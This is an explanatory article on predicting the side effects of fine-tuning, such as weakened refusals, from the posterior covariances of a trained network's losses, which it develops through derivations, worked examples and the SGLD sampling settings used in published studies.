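# Predicting how fine-tuning will change a model from its equilibrium loss fluctuations

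## The question and the terms it uses

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Developers use it to fit a general language model to a particular job, but it often changes more than they intended. Linear response theory, a branch of statistical physics, offers a way to estimate those changes before the training. Physicists use the small random motions of an undisturbed material to predict how it will react to a weak disturbance. For a neural network, the disturbance is a change in the training data, and the random motions are small variations in the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets.

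Suppose a company has a chat model that refuses dangerous requests, and wants to fine-tune it on its customer-service transcripts, in which the human agents almost never turn a customer down. Before paying for the training run, the company wants to know whether the model will refuse less often afterwards, and whether its biases or its errors on unrelated questions will change. Reading the transcripts may not answer these questions. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, describes a case in which training on archaic bird names led a model to adopt a nineteenth-century persona and give different answers on subjects unrelated to birds.

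Biases can also enter unnoticed. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) work with a reward model, a network that scores another model's replies during that model's training. Reward models learn from pairs of replies in which people have marked the better one. In open datasets of these pairs, the longer reply is marked better 56 to 63 per cent of the time. Although this imbalance is mild, reward models trained on the pairs strongly favour longer replies.

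Fine-tuning a large model just to see how it changes is expensive. One trial run would also not fully answer the company's question, because runs with identical settings can end differently, as Luo, Wang and Tang (2026) point out in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) treats the question as a research task, which is to predict unintended biases and changes in safety from the dataset before any tuning. Its simpler baselines include a keyword search and a language model's judgement of the text. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) contains a prompt for such a judgement, which gives a language model the whole dataset and requests a ranked list of likely changes in behaviour, including refusal patterns. At that stage the judge has only the dataset and no measurements of the model to be fine-tuned.

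The linear-response proposal starts from those measurements and requires no fine-tuning. The experimenter randomly varies the trained chat model's weights, staying close to the trained values and favouring settings at which the model still does well on its original data. At each setting, the experimenter records how well the model predicts the transcripts, the original data and a set of refusals. If the model tends to predict refusals worse at settings where it predicts the transcripts better, the forecast is that training on the transcripts will weaken refusals. If its performance on the two varies independently, the forecast is no change. Baker and colleagues brought this kind of measurement to neural networks in *Structural Inference* (2025).

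### Loss, data and the shift between them

The *loss* measures how badly a model predicts an example. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that followed. The loss on a next word is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. The loss depends on the model's weights, written *w*, so changing the weights raises or lowers the loss on every example.

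A *data distribution* generates examples, each with some probability. The chat model's original training data come from a distribution *q*. The average loss over all of *q* is the *population loss* L(w), which nobody can compute exactly because that would require every example *q* could produce. The company can compute the *empirical loss* L_n(w), the average over the n examples it has.

The transcripts come from a different source, the *probe distribution* q′. To make the idea of a small change in the data precise, the theory mixes the two:

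(1−h)q + hq′

The number h is the size of the shift. At h = 0 the training data are unchanged, at h = 0.01 one example in a hundred is a transcript, and at h = 1 every example is. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, gives the example of a training set of GitHub code and WikiText articles in which the share of code rises slightly and the share of articles falls.

For any weights w, the population loss on the mixture is L(w) + hΔL(w), where the *loss difference* ΔL(w) is the loss on the transcripts minus the loss on the original data. Weights with a low ΔL do comparatively well on the transcripts.

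An *observable*, written φ, is any number computed from the weights. The company cares about refusals, so it might choose the average loss on recorded refusals of a few hundred dangerous requests. If φ rises, the model on average assigns those refusals a lower probability. Hoogland mentions that one could also track vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to break its rules. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) always uses the loss on some dataset as the observable, because it is easy to measure and varies smoothly with the weights. This loss is only a proxy for behaviour, since the refusal loss can rise for some time before the model complies with any request it used to refuse.

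### The posterior and its fluctuations

Training ends at one particular setting of the weights, w*. The theory works with a whole cloud of settings. A *posterior* is a probability distribution over weights that gives more probability to settings with a lower loss. It is proportional to

exp(−nβL(w)) × prior

where the *prior* is a distribution over the weights chosen without reference to the data. The number β is the *inverse temperature*, and it usually appears in the product nβ. It sets how steeply the probability falls as the loss rises. Take two settings that are equally likely under the prior and whose losses differ by 0.01. At nβ = 100 the better one is about 2.7 times as probable as the other; at nβ = 1,000 it is about 22,000 times as probable. A high value therefore gives a tight cloud and a low value a loose one. With β = 1 and the empirical loss in place of L, the formula gives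 the ordinary posterior of Bayesian statistics, as Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, a primer on the subject, explain.

A large network can have many separate regions of low loss, and a posterior over all possible weights could spread across them. Most of those regions would have nothing to do with the company's model. Wang and colleagues therefore use a *local posterior*, which stays near the trained weights w*. The usual method, given in *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), replaces the prior with a Gaussian centred on w*, exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). Probability then falls off with the squared distance from w*, and a larger γ makes it fall faster. Researchers sample from the local posterior with SGLD, a noisy form of gradient descent.

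The remaining term is *covariance*, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. To find it, take each quantity's deviation from its own average, multiply the two deviations, and average the products over the samples. Four samples of the chat model's weights, with invented figures, are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Sampled weights | Loss difference ΔL | Refusal loss φ |
|---|---|---|
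| A | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The averages are 0.5 and 1.1. Sample A is 0.1 below the average on ΔL and 0.2 above it on φ, so the product of its deviations is −0.02. The product for sample D is −0.01, and the products for B and C are zero because their ΔL is average. The covariance is the mean of the four products, −0.0075. It is negative because the weights that do best on the transcripts do worst on refusals.

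The forecast comes from the *susceptibility* χ, which is the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes with h, divided by nβ. By the *fluctuation–response relation*, χ equals minus the covariance of φ and ΔL. In the example, χ is 0.0075. At nβ = 100, the average refusal loss would rise at a rate of 0.75 per unit of h, so replacing one training example in a hundred with a transcript (h = 0.01) should raise it from 1.1 to about 1.1075. *Linear response* is the approximation that keeps only the part of the change proportional to h.

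### Equilibrium, and what a magnet's fluctuations reveal

These ideas were used earlier to describe magnets, where they are easier to picture. A magnet contains many atomic spins, each acting as a tiny magnet. If the magnet stays at a fixed temperature for long enough, it reaches *equilibrium*, where the spins keep flipping but the probability of each arrangement no longer changes. That probability is proportional to exp(−βH), where H is the arrangement's energy. The posterior has the same form, with the loss in place of the energy.

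The magnetisation is the total of all the spins, and at equilibrium it fluctuates around its average. A weak magnetic field shifts that average, and the shift per unit of field equals β times the variance of the magnetisation (its covariance with itself) before the field was applied. So the more widely the magnetisation fluctuates without a field, the more a weak field shifts its average. This is because when many arrangements of the spins have nearly the same energy, heat alone moves the magnet among them, and a weak field is enough to make some more likely than others.

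For the chat model, a setting of the weights corresponds to an arrangement of spins, the move towards transcripts to the field, and the refusal loss to the magnetisation. The "equilibrium" fluctuations are the changes in the loss as the weights vary across the local posterior while the data stay fixed.

Covariances can also reveal how a system is put together. Elliott and Murfet show this with the Ising model, a standard simplified magnet in which spins sit on a grid, take the value +1 or −1, and have lower energy when neighbours agree. They use a 20 by 20 grid and delete a column of spins down the middle to form a wall, leaving one site active as a gap. The grid's edges wrap around, so a second route connects the two halves, but it is long and carries little influence at moderate temperatures. They pick one spin in the left half as a probe and draw 20,000 random arrangements from the equilibrium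 distribution at each of a range of temperatures. From these they compute the covariance of the probe spin with the total magnetisation of each half. Multiplying each covariance by β gives that half's response to a weak field acting on the probe alone.

When the magnet is hot (β below about 0.2), the spins are almost independent and both covariances are small. At intermediate temperatures, the spins in the probe's half begin to vary with it, while the wall shields the other half. Near β = 0.35, the covariance with the probe's own half is more than 25 times the covariance with the far half, so these two numbers are enough to tell which side of the wall the probe is on. Close to the critical value, β ≈ 0.44, correlations extend far enough to pass through the gap, and the ratio falls towards 1. The signal therefore depends heavily on temperature, which raises the question of whether it depends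 as heavily on nβ in a network.

At still lower temperatures, both measured covariances collapse because the simulated magnet gets stuck in arrangements with most spins up or in arrangements with most spins down, and never visits the other group. The true equilibrium distribution includes both groups, and its covariances are large. Elliott and Murfet compare the stuck simulation to the local posterior, which by design stays in one region of weight space.

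Another of their experiments uses several probes at once. A wall separates the top right of the grid from the bottom right, and the left half is open to both. Near the critical temperature, each probe has a covariance of 25 to 41 with its own region. The covariance between the two walled-off regions is 0 to 1. A probe in the upper part of the open region has a covariance of about 15 with the top right and about 3 with the bottom right, so the table of covariances also shows where the probe is within its region. For a network, the equivalent table has a row for each observable and a column for each training example.

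### Three claims behind the forecast

If the company's forecast turned out wrong, the error could have come from any of three sources, and ruling out one would not rule out the others.

**The relation between fluctuations and response is mathematically exact for an infinitesimal shift of a posterior.** Elliott and Murfet note that the version for a finite dataset, where the disturbance is a tiny change in the weight given to one training example, holds for any posterior and does not require a large dataset. The relation gives the slope, at h = 0, of an average over a cloud of weights. Estimates of that slope can still be wrong, because a sampler that explores the cloud poorly will return the wrong covariance, as happened with the stuck magnet.

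**A trained network resembles a sample from its local posterior.** The company will deploy one network, produced by an optimiser that took steps to reduce the loss for a limited time. Part of the theory assumes that w* is a local minimum of the population loss, but the real w* is wherever training stopped, as Elliott and Murfet acknowledge. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland presents Bayesian learning as an idealised model of gradient descent, to be judged by whether its predictions hold in networks trained the ordinary way. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between an expectation under a localised posterior and what a network does when its training continues. Repeated training runs give a spread of results to compare with the effect of interest, which a single posterior average does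 not provide. Luo and colleagues describe differences between identical runs, so a forecast could be right about the average and still be wrong about the model that the company ends up with.

Real fine-tuning may not be a small shift. The company would quite possibly train on its transcripts alone, which is h = 1, the far end of the mixture. A short run may leave the weights close to where they began, but the model's behaviour can still change. For models trained on a few examples with a squared-error loss, Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much predictions must change on other inputs. The bound depends on how much the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights overlap with the directions that matter for those inputs. Their theorem concerns fine-tuning that stays close enough to its starting point for the model's outputs to change almost in proportion to the weights,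 so a linear approximation may still predict a side effect that nobody expected from reading the data.

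## Why loss fluctuations give the first-order response

The proof of the fluctuation–response relation takes only a few lines, because the data enter the posterior through a single exponential.

With a share h of probe data in the mixture, the loss is L(w) + hΔL(w), so the posterior is proportional to

exp(−nβL(w)) × exp(−nβhΔL(w)) × prior

At h = 0 the middle factor equals 1 and the formula gives the original posterior. At any other h, the new posterior is the original one with the probability of each setting w multiplied by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), and the total then scaled back to 1. Writing E for an average over the original posterior and E_h for an average over the new one,

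E_h[φ] = E[φ exp(−nβhΔL)] / E[exp(−nβhΔL)]

The right-hand side contains only averages over the original posterior. To find the slope at h = 0, differentiate the top and the bottom. The exponential equals 1 there, and its derivative is −nβΔL. The numerator therefore starts at E[φ] and changes at the rate −nβE[φΔL], while the denominator starts at 1 and changes at the rate −nβE[ΔL]. The quotient rule combines them:

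dE_h[φ]/dh at h = 0 = −nβ(E[φΔL] − E[φ]E[ΔL]) = −nβ Cov[φ, ΔL]

Dividing the first-order response by nβ gives the susceptibility χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL]. The product E[φ]E[ΔL] in the covariance comes from rescaling the total probability to 1. Without it, adding a constant to ΔL would change the prediction, even though the constant doesn't change the probability distribution over the weights.

The four invented samples of the chat model's weights illustrate the same result without calculus. In the original posterior, each sample counts for 25 per cent. At nβ = 100 and h = 0.01, the factor exp(−nβhΔL) is exp(−0.4), or 0.670, for sample A, 0.607 for B and C, and 0.549 for D. After rescaling, A counts for 27.6 per cent, B and C for 24.9 per cent each, and D for 22.6 per cent. Sample A predicts the transcripts best and the refusals worst, so its larger share raises the average refusal loss from 1.1 to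 1.1076, close to the linear forecast of 1.1075. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, show that differentiating such sample weights gives the same estimate as computing the sample covariance.

One could use the reweighted average at any h without the linear approximation, but this works badly for large shifts. At h = 0.5, sample A would count for about 99 per cent of the average, so the forecast would depend almost entirely on a single setting of the weights.

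The proof exchanges a derivative and an integral. Giordano and colleagues state the condition for this, which is roughly that the changed density and its derivative must stay below functions with a finite integral. A local posterior meets this condition easily. A language model's loss is never negative, so the exponential of minus the loss never exceeds 1, and the Gaussian around w* shrinks very fast with distance. The condition could fail only if the observable or the loss grew faster than the Gaussian shrinks.

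We can check the sign by using ΔL itself as the observable. The slope is then −nβ times the variance of ΔL, so it is negative whenever ΔL varies, and adding a small share of transcripts lowers the average loss on transcripts relative to the loss on the original data. The slope for the refusal loss can have either sign, so the company has to measure it.

### One set of samples for every candidate dataset

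ΔL is an average over the probe data, and this makes the method much cheaper than it first appears. Write ℓ_z(w) for the loss on a single example z. The *per-example susceptibility* is

χ_z = −Cov[φ, ℓ_z − L]

It measures how φ responds when training puts slightly more weight on z at the expense of everything else. Since ΔL is the average of ℓ_z − L over examples drawn from q′, and the covariance of φ with an average is the average of the covariances,

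χ for the probe distribution q′ = the average of χ_z over examples z from q′

Baker and colleagues prove this in *Structural Inference*. If the examples come from the original distribution q, the average is zero, because replacing some training data with other data from q has no effect.

The company therefore doesn't need the transcripts for sampling, which uses only the original data. It can then run any examples through the sampled weight settings, record their losses, and compute a χ_z for each example. With 1,000 sampled settings and 5,000 candidate examples, this produces a table of five million losses. To make a forecast for any dataset drawn from those examples, the company averages the χ_z values of the examples in it.

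The breakdown can also show where a side effect comes from. In the company's example, χ was 0.0075. Suppose that three quarters of the transcripts are order enquiries with an average χ_z of 0.002, and one quarter are refund disputes with an average of 0.024. The overall average is still 0.0075, but the disputes account for four fifths of it. If the company left out the disputes and kept h the same, the forecast slope at nβ = 100 would fall from 0.75 to 0.2.

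Linearity also covers removing data. Elliott and Murfet extend the definition to any signed change in the distribution whose gains and losses of probability cancel. If adding a kind of example raises φ, removing the same small amount lowers it by as much, to first order.

A unit of h means replacing all of q with q′, which is a much bigger change when q′ is a foreign language than when it is a slightly different mix of English articles. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against reading much into the relative sizes of susceptibilities for different shifts. This is a limitation for anyone asking which kind of data the model is most sensitive to, but it matters less to the company, which wants to know the effect of a given number of transcripts, however unusual they are.

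### The version for a finite dataset

So far L has been the population loss. A second version of the identity starts from the n examples actually held. Give example i a weight ρ_i, so that ρ_i = 1 is normal training, ρ_i = 0 deletes the example and ρ_i = 2 duplicates it. The posterior is then proportional to

exp(−β(ρ_1ℓ_1(w) + … + ρ_nℓ_n(w))) × prior

Differentiating with respect to one weight, exactly as before, gives

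dE[φ]/dρ_i at ρ = 1 = −β Cov[φ, ℓ_i]

Here the average and covariance are over the posterior built from the empirical loss. Statisticians have long studied this kind of change when checking regression models. *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (2025) defines the influence of an observation as the effect of deleting it or, more generally, of changing its weight.

This formula is exact for any n, but it gives only a derivative. Deleting an example changes its weight by a full unit, so the forecast of the deletion's effect, β Cov[φ, ℓ_i], is again a linear approximation.

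A transcript that is not yet in the training set has a weight of 0, and the same calculation gives −β Cov[φ, ℓ_new] as the effect of raising that weight. The mixture formula contains nβ instead of β because replacing a share h of the n examples adds nh transcripts. It also reduces the weight of every original example by h. Adding up the effects of these changes gives −nβh times the covariance of φ with the difference between the average transcript loss and L_n, which is the mixture formula with the empirical loss in place of the population loss.

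Elliott and Murfet keep both versions because each serves a different purpose. The population loss varies smoothly as one distribution turns into another, but a fixed list of n examples cannot change gradually in this way. They report that the finite version approaches the population value as nβ grows and β shrinks towards zero, so n must grow faster than nβ.

### A model with one weight

We can check the forecast by hand for a model with a single weight, w. The training loss L = w²/2 is lowest at w = 0, and the probe loss 5(w − 1)² is lowest at w = 1. The observable is the weight, φ = w, and nβ = 300. With a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−150w²), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/300.

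The loss difference is

ΔL = 5(w − 1)² − w²/2 = 4.5w² − 10w + 5

Its covariance with w has three parts. The constant contributes nothing. The squared term also contributes nothing, because the posterior is symmetric and positive values of w cancel negative ones. The remaining term contributes −10 times the variance, so

Cov[w, ΔL] = −10/300

The predicted slope is −300 × (−10/300) = 10. At h = 0.001, when one example in a thousand comes from the probe data, the predicted average weight is 0.0100.

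The mixed loss is still quadratic, so the posterior average is at its minimum. Setting the derivative (1 − h)w + 10h(w − 1) to zero gives the exact answer, w = 10h/(1 + 9h), which is 0.0099 at h = 0.001. The first-order estimate is slightly off because the probe loss is more sharply curved than the training loss, so each further step towards w = 1 takes slightly more probe data.

The shift of 0.01 is much smaller than the samples' standard deviation of about 0.058, so comparing one sample from the old posterior with one from the new would not reveal it. Estimating the covariance makes the shift detectable because it pools many samples. With 1,000 independent draws, the standard error of the estimated slope would be about 0.45, so the estimate would typically fall between 9.5 and 10.5.

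In this model, the slope does not depend on nβ. Doubling nβ halves the variance, and the two changes cancel. The cancellation is exact because the loss is quadratic and the observable is linear, but it holds approximately for any loss with a well-rounded minimum once nβ is large.

### The classical influence function as a limit

As nβ grows, the posterior contracts around w*. If the loss there curves upwards in every direction, the posterior comes to look like a Gaussian whose covariance matrix is H⁻¹/(nβ). H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of L, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Over such a small region, φ and ΔL are nearly straight lines, so only their gradients at w* matter. Writing these gradients as g_φ and g_Δ,

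Cov[φ, ΔL] ≈ g_φᵀ H⁻¹ g_Δ / (nβ)

Multiplying by −nβ gives a slope of −g_φᵀ H⁻¹ g_Δ, and nβ has dropped out.

This is the classical *influence function*, which statisticians derived without a posterior by working out how far the minimum of the loss moves when the data change. The gradient of L + hΔL is zero at the minimum for the mixed data. Differentiating this condition with respect to h at h = 0 gives H(dw*/dh) + g_Δ = 0, so the minimum moves at the rate −H⁻¹g_Δ, and φ changes at g_φ times that rate. In the one-weight model, H = 1, g_φ = 1 and g_Δ = −10, so φ changes at a rate of 10, as before.

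So in this limit, two quite different experiments give the same number. One measures random variation around a fixed minimum, and the other moves the minimum by changing the data. Both depend on how steeply the training loss rises. In suitable coordinates the Hessian has only its *eigenvalues* λ_i, one curvature for each direction in weight space, and the covariance becomes a sum over directions:

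Cov[φ, ΔL] ≈ (1/nβ) × sum over i of (1/λ_i) × (slope of φ along i) × (slope of ΔL along i)

Each direction is weighted by 1/λ_i, so the flattest ones dominate. If φ and ΔL have the same slopes along two directions with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the flat direction contributes 100 times as much. At nβ = 300, the samples spread about 0.058 along the steep direction and 0.58 along the flat one. Retraining also moves the weights further along the flat direction, because the loss on the original data rises slowly there and a small gradient from the probe data can move them a long way.

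For the chat model, this suggests that side effects on refusals are most likely when some change to the weights hardly affects the original training loss but alters the predictions on both transcripts and refusals. If refusals make up a tiny part of the original data, the training loss may penalize such a change only slightly.

The Gaussian that confines a local posterior limits the effect of flat directions. With strength γ, it adds γ/(nβ) to every curvature, so direction i has weight 1/(λ_i + γ/(nβ)). If γ/(nβ) = 0.1 in the example with two directions, the flat one contributes only 10 times as much as the steep one. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with this Gaussian, the leading term is the *damped* influence function, which practitioners already used to keep the inverse Hessian bounded.

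The damping also changes the forecast. In the one-weight model, setting γ = 300 with nβ = 300 doubles the effective curvature and halves the slope, from 10 to 5. Both slopes are correct for their own posteriors, but the slope of 5 assumes that a Gaussian term keeps holding the weights near w* while the data change. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such term unless the developer adds one, so a local forecast can understate how far φ will move.

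### When the Hessian has no inverse

In a neural network, some curvatures are zero, partly because different weights can give exactly the same outputs. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the outputs unchanged. When a curvature λ_i is zero, 1/λ_i is undefined, so the Hessian has no inverse.

The covariance also has a practical advantage because it doesn't require the Hessian, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a billion weights. Methods such as EK-FAC replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix built layer by layer. Kreer and colleagues, who use EK-FAC as their main comparison, note that fitting this matrix on more data doesn't remove the error from the simplification, and that EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers.

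The covariance formula also remains finite where the classical influence function breaks down. If the training loss in the one-weight model is changed to L = w⁴ and everything else stays the same, the curvature at the minimum is zero, so the classical formula would divide by zero. The posterior, proportional to exp(−300w⁴), is still a proper distribution, with a variance of about 0.0195. The covariance of w and ΔL is −10 times this variance, which gives a predicted slope of about 58.5. At h = 0.001, the predicted average weight is 0.0585, and the exact posterior average is about 0.0554.

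The minimum of the mixed loss, however, is at w = 0.130, more than twice as far from zero. Near h = 0 it moves in proportion to the cube root of h, so its slope there is infinite, which is in a sense what dividing by zero gave. The covariance gives the slope of the posterior average instead. The two slopes are nearly equal when the minimum is well-rounded and nβ is large, but they can differ a great deal when the minimum is flat. The slope of the posterior average then depends on nβ, and in this model it grows with the square root of nβ. Even in this simple case, a developer whose optimiser runs all the way to the new minimum would get a larger change than the posterior forecast.

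Directions along which the training loss is constant need separate treatment, because only the prior confines the samples there. If moving along such a direction leaves every prediction unchanged, as in the doubling and halving example, the losses on transcripts and refusals are also constant and the direction contributes nothing. Elliott and Murfet's general condition for this is that all the lowest-loss weights define the same probability model. The condition holds whenever some weights reproduce the true distribution exactly.

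No language model reproduces its training distribution exactly, so this condition is of limited help. Some weight changes might affect transcripts without changing the original loss, for instance if the original data contained nothing like those transcripts. Along such a direction, the spread of the samples depends on γ, which the experimenter chose. The covariance is still well defined, but its size depends partly on that choice. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous account yet of how to set β and γ.

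### Observables with a zero gradient

The influence function uses the gradient of φ at w*. This gradient is zero for some observables, such as the training loss, which w* minimizes. The response then has no leading term and depends on finer details of the loss.

In the one-weight model with L = w²/2, the observable φ = w² is twice the training loss. Its covariance with ΔL comes entirely from the 4.5w² term in ΔL and equals 9/(nβ)², so the slope is −9/(nβ), or −0.03. The slope is negative because adding probe data makes the mixed loss more sharply curved, which narrows the posterior and lowers the average of w².

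Adding a cubic term αw³/6 makes the loss lopsided, and a small fourth-power term keeps w = 0 the lowest point. If α is positive, the loss rises faster on the right than on the left, so samples with large w² tend to have negative w. Elliott and Murfet calculate that the covariance of w² and w is −2α/(nβ)² when the curvature is 1. Since ΔL contains −10w, the slope becomes −(9 + 20α)/(nβ). With α = 1 it is about −0.097, more than three times its previous size. The cubic term had no effect at leading order on the forecast for w, but it accounts for most of the response here.

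This matters for *Structural Inference*, where the observable is the increase in training loss when only one part of the network varies. This observable has zero gradient at a minimum. Elliott and Murfet show that the response of the whole network's training loss to a single example has two leading parts. One depends on the difference between the curvature of that example's loss and the average curvature, and the other on the product of the example's gradient and the cubic coefficients of L. They take the clear patterns that Baker and colleagues found across examples as direct evidence of cubic terms. That seems premature, because the curvature part also varies between examples and can produce patterns even though it averages to zero over the training data.

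Kreer and colleagues also calculate some of the corrections to the influence function, including one that depends on the curvatures of φ and of the example's loss. But they treat the posterior as exactly Gaussian, which leaves out the skew that a cubic term produces. The covariance estimated from real samples includes both effects.

Forecasts for these observables are also less reliable. In the quadratic model at h = 0.001, the linear forecast is that the average of w² will fall by 0.00003, but it rises by about 0.00007. The average weight has moved away from zero, and the square of that movement outweighs the narrowing of the distribution. At the same h, the forecast for w itself was within 1 per cent. The company's refusal loss should usually behave more like w, because training makes the average gradient over all the data zero but not necessarily the gradient on refusals alone.

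### From physics to Bayesian statistics and neural networks

Elliott and Murfet credit the identity to the physicist Ryogo Kubo, citing a 1966 article on the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. *Estimating linear response statistics using orthogonal polynomials* (2019) explains that physicists use related results to calculate viscosity, diffusion and heat conductivity from microscopic fluctuations. Their version often concerns systems that change over time, and the covariance is between quantities at two different times in the undisturbed system. The version for a posterior compares two equilibria and doesn't involve time, so the company can't use it to predict how long the change in refusals would take.

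The 2019 paper describes the main problem in its setting as estimating the unknown equilibrium distribution. A posterior is easier in this respect because we know the distribution up to a constant and can compute the disturbance ΔL from the losses, but drawing samples from it is difficult.

Statisticians arrived at the same mathematics by studying how the result of a Bayesian analysis depends on the prior, which two reasonable people may choose differently. Repeating the analysis for a whole class of priors takes a lot of computation, so researchers in the 1980s and 1990s began to calculate how fast the result changes as the prior moves away from a starting point. *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations* (Gustafson, 1996) adds a small function u to the prior π and shows that the posterior average of a quantity g changes at a rate equal to the posterior covariance of g and u/π.

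Elliott and Murfet describe their formula for weighting one data point as Gustafson's "local case sensitivity". Gustafson's paper is about changes to the prior, but its formula also covers changes to the data, because multiplying the prior by exp(−nβhΔL) has exactly the same effect on the posterior as changing the data. For small h, this means choosing u/π = −nβΔL, and putting that into Gustafson's formula gives the result derived above. Gustafson also gave a reason to study particular averages instead of the whole posterior, which is that local measures of how much the whole posterior changes tend to grow without limit as the sample size increases, even though posteriors from different priors converge.

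Millar and Stewart (2007) weighted individual observations in *Assessment of locally influential observations in Bayesian models*. They pointed out that weighting generally gives a "quasi-posterior", because no formal model of how the data arose would produce an observation with a weight of, say, 0.9. This does not affect the derivative, which requires only a distribution that can be normalised.

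Giordano and colleagues proved one theorem that covers the different cases. For any smooth change to the logarithm of the posterior density, whether it comes from the prior, the model or the data, the derivative of a quantity's average is the quantity's covariance with the rate of that change. They list several earlier versions, going back to Diaconis and Freedman in 1986. They used the identity in reverse, because some fast approximations to a posterior give good averages but poor covariances. They perturbed the approximation slightly, measured how its averages moved, and calculated the covariances from those movements. They called these estimates "linear response", a name borrowed from statistical mechanics. In their experiments, the results closely matched those from sampling and took less than a tenth of the time in some cases.

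Work on neural networks uses the identity in its original direction, to compute responses from covariances. Baker and colleagues applied it to mixtures of data distributions and to observables tied to parts of a network. Kreer and colleagues applied it to the weights of single training examples and named the result the *Bayesian influence function* (BIF). The BIF of training example i on test example j is minus the covariance of their losses, with β set to 1. Kreer and colleagues write β_i for the weight of example i, not for an inverse temperature.

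Both groups used a local posterior. A statistician can sample the full posterior of a regression with a few coefficients without choosing a neighbourhood, but this is infeasible for a network with billions of weights. Even the local posterior of such a network is hard to sample well.

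## Measuring the fluctuations of a trained network

The forecast requires samples from the local posterior, and nobody knows how to draw them directly for a large network. SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics) produces approximate samples by starting at the trained weights w* and taking many small, noisy steps. Each step follows the rule

new w = w − (ε/2) × [nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × η

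The first term in the brackets is the gradient of L_m, the average loss on a random *minibatch* of m training examples, multiplied by nβ. It pushes the weights towards lower loss. The second term pulls them back towards w*, more strongly the further they have moved. The last term, η, is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 for every weight, which keeps the weights from settling at a minimum. The *step size* ε scales the bracketed terms by ε/2 and the noise by √ε because, for small ε, this balance makes the visited weights follow the local posterior.

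The full measurement, as Kreer and colleagues set it out, has five steps:

1. Set the weights to w*.
2. Run the model on every training example and every query of interest, and record each loss. For the company, the queries are the recorded refusals, and the candidate transcripts join the training examples.
3. Take an SGLD step on a new minibatch. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chain has supplied T draws.
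4. Return to w* and run another chain with different random numbers, until there are C chains.
5. Subtract each example's average loss over all CT draws, multiply each training example's deviations by each query's, add up the products and divide by CT − 1.

The result is a covariance matrix with a row for each training example and a column for each query. The negative of each entry is the Bayesian influence of one example on one query. The susceptibility χ_z also requires the query's covariance with the average training loss, because extra weight on one example takes weight from the others.

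A fault in Wang and colleagues' data illustrates this second part. Their software cut off 2,504 of 77,012 preference pairs before the end of the prompt, which left the two replies in each pair identical. The loss on such a pair is 0.69 whatever the weights are, so its covariance with any query is zero. Yet all 2,504 pairs had the same non-zero susceptibilities, which came entirely from taking weight away from the useful pairs. Wang and colleagues removed the faulty pairs.

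An experimenter can also let only some of the weights vary. In their language-model experiments, Kreer and colleagues varied the attention weights and, in some runs, the weights of the layers between the attention layers. The covariances then describe a network whose other weights are frozen, so they may poorly predict the effects of fine-tuning all the weights.

### Settings that define the posterior and settings that explore it

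The formula for the local posterior contains γ and nβ, so changing either one changes the quantity being measured. The step size, number of draws and number of chains affect only how accurate the estimate is. The first five rows of this table give settings from Kreer and colleagues, and the last row gives settings from Wang and colleagues. Inception-v1 and ResNet-9 are image classifiers, and Pythia is a family of open language models.

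| Experiment | nβ | γ | γ/(nβ) | Step size ε | Chains × draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 15 × 1,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 1,000 |
| Pythia, cost comparison | 30 | 300 | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 500 |
| ResNet-9 | 200 | 10,000 | 50 | 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 100 |
| Pythia-14M | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 300 |
| Reward model, 9 billion weights | 300 | 50,000 | 167 | 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 100 |

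The fourth column gives γ/(nβ), the amount that γ adds to every curvature. With the reward model's settings, this makes directions with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 count almost equally. If γ/(nβ) is far above nearly all the curvatures, the leading term of the covariance is the product of the two gradients divided by γ. Kreer and colleagues' GradSim method computes that product with one gradient per example and no sampling, which takes much less compute. How closely this approximation holds in a real network depends on how many directions have curvatures above γ/(nβ).

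Kreer and colleagues describe nβ as controlling the resolution at which the sampler measures the loss. They tune it as a single number, partly because a network trained for a limited time may not have learned from its n examples as fully as Bayesian theory assumes. The resolution could even affect the sign of a forecast. Their covariances predicted that training on pictures of oranges would lower the loss on a photograph of a lemon, while the Hessian approximation EK-FAC predicted that it would raise it. They suggest that both may be right, because at a coarse resolution any picture of fruit helps the model to recognise fruit, while at a fine resolution pictures of oranges make lemons harder to distinguish. They have not yet tested this by varying the settings.

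The step size and chain length determine how much of the posterior a chain covers. The effect of starting at w* fades over about 2/(ε(nβλ + γ)) steps along a direction of curvature λ. With nβ = 300, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0, it fades in about 7 steps when the curvature is 1 and about 670 when it is 0.01. The flat directions can dominate the forecast, and they are the slowest to sample. Setting γ = 30 reduces the 670 steps to about 60, but it also changes the posterior.

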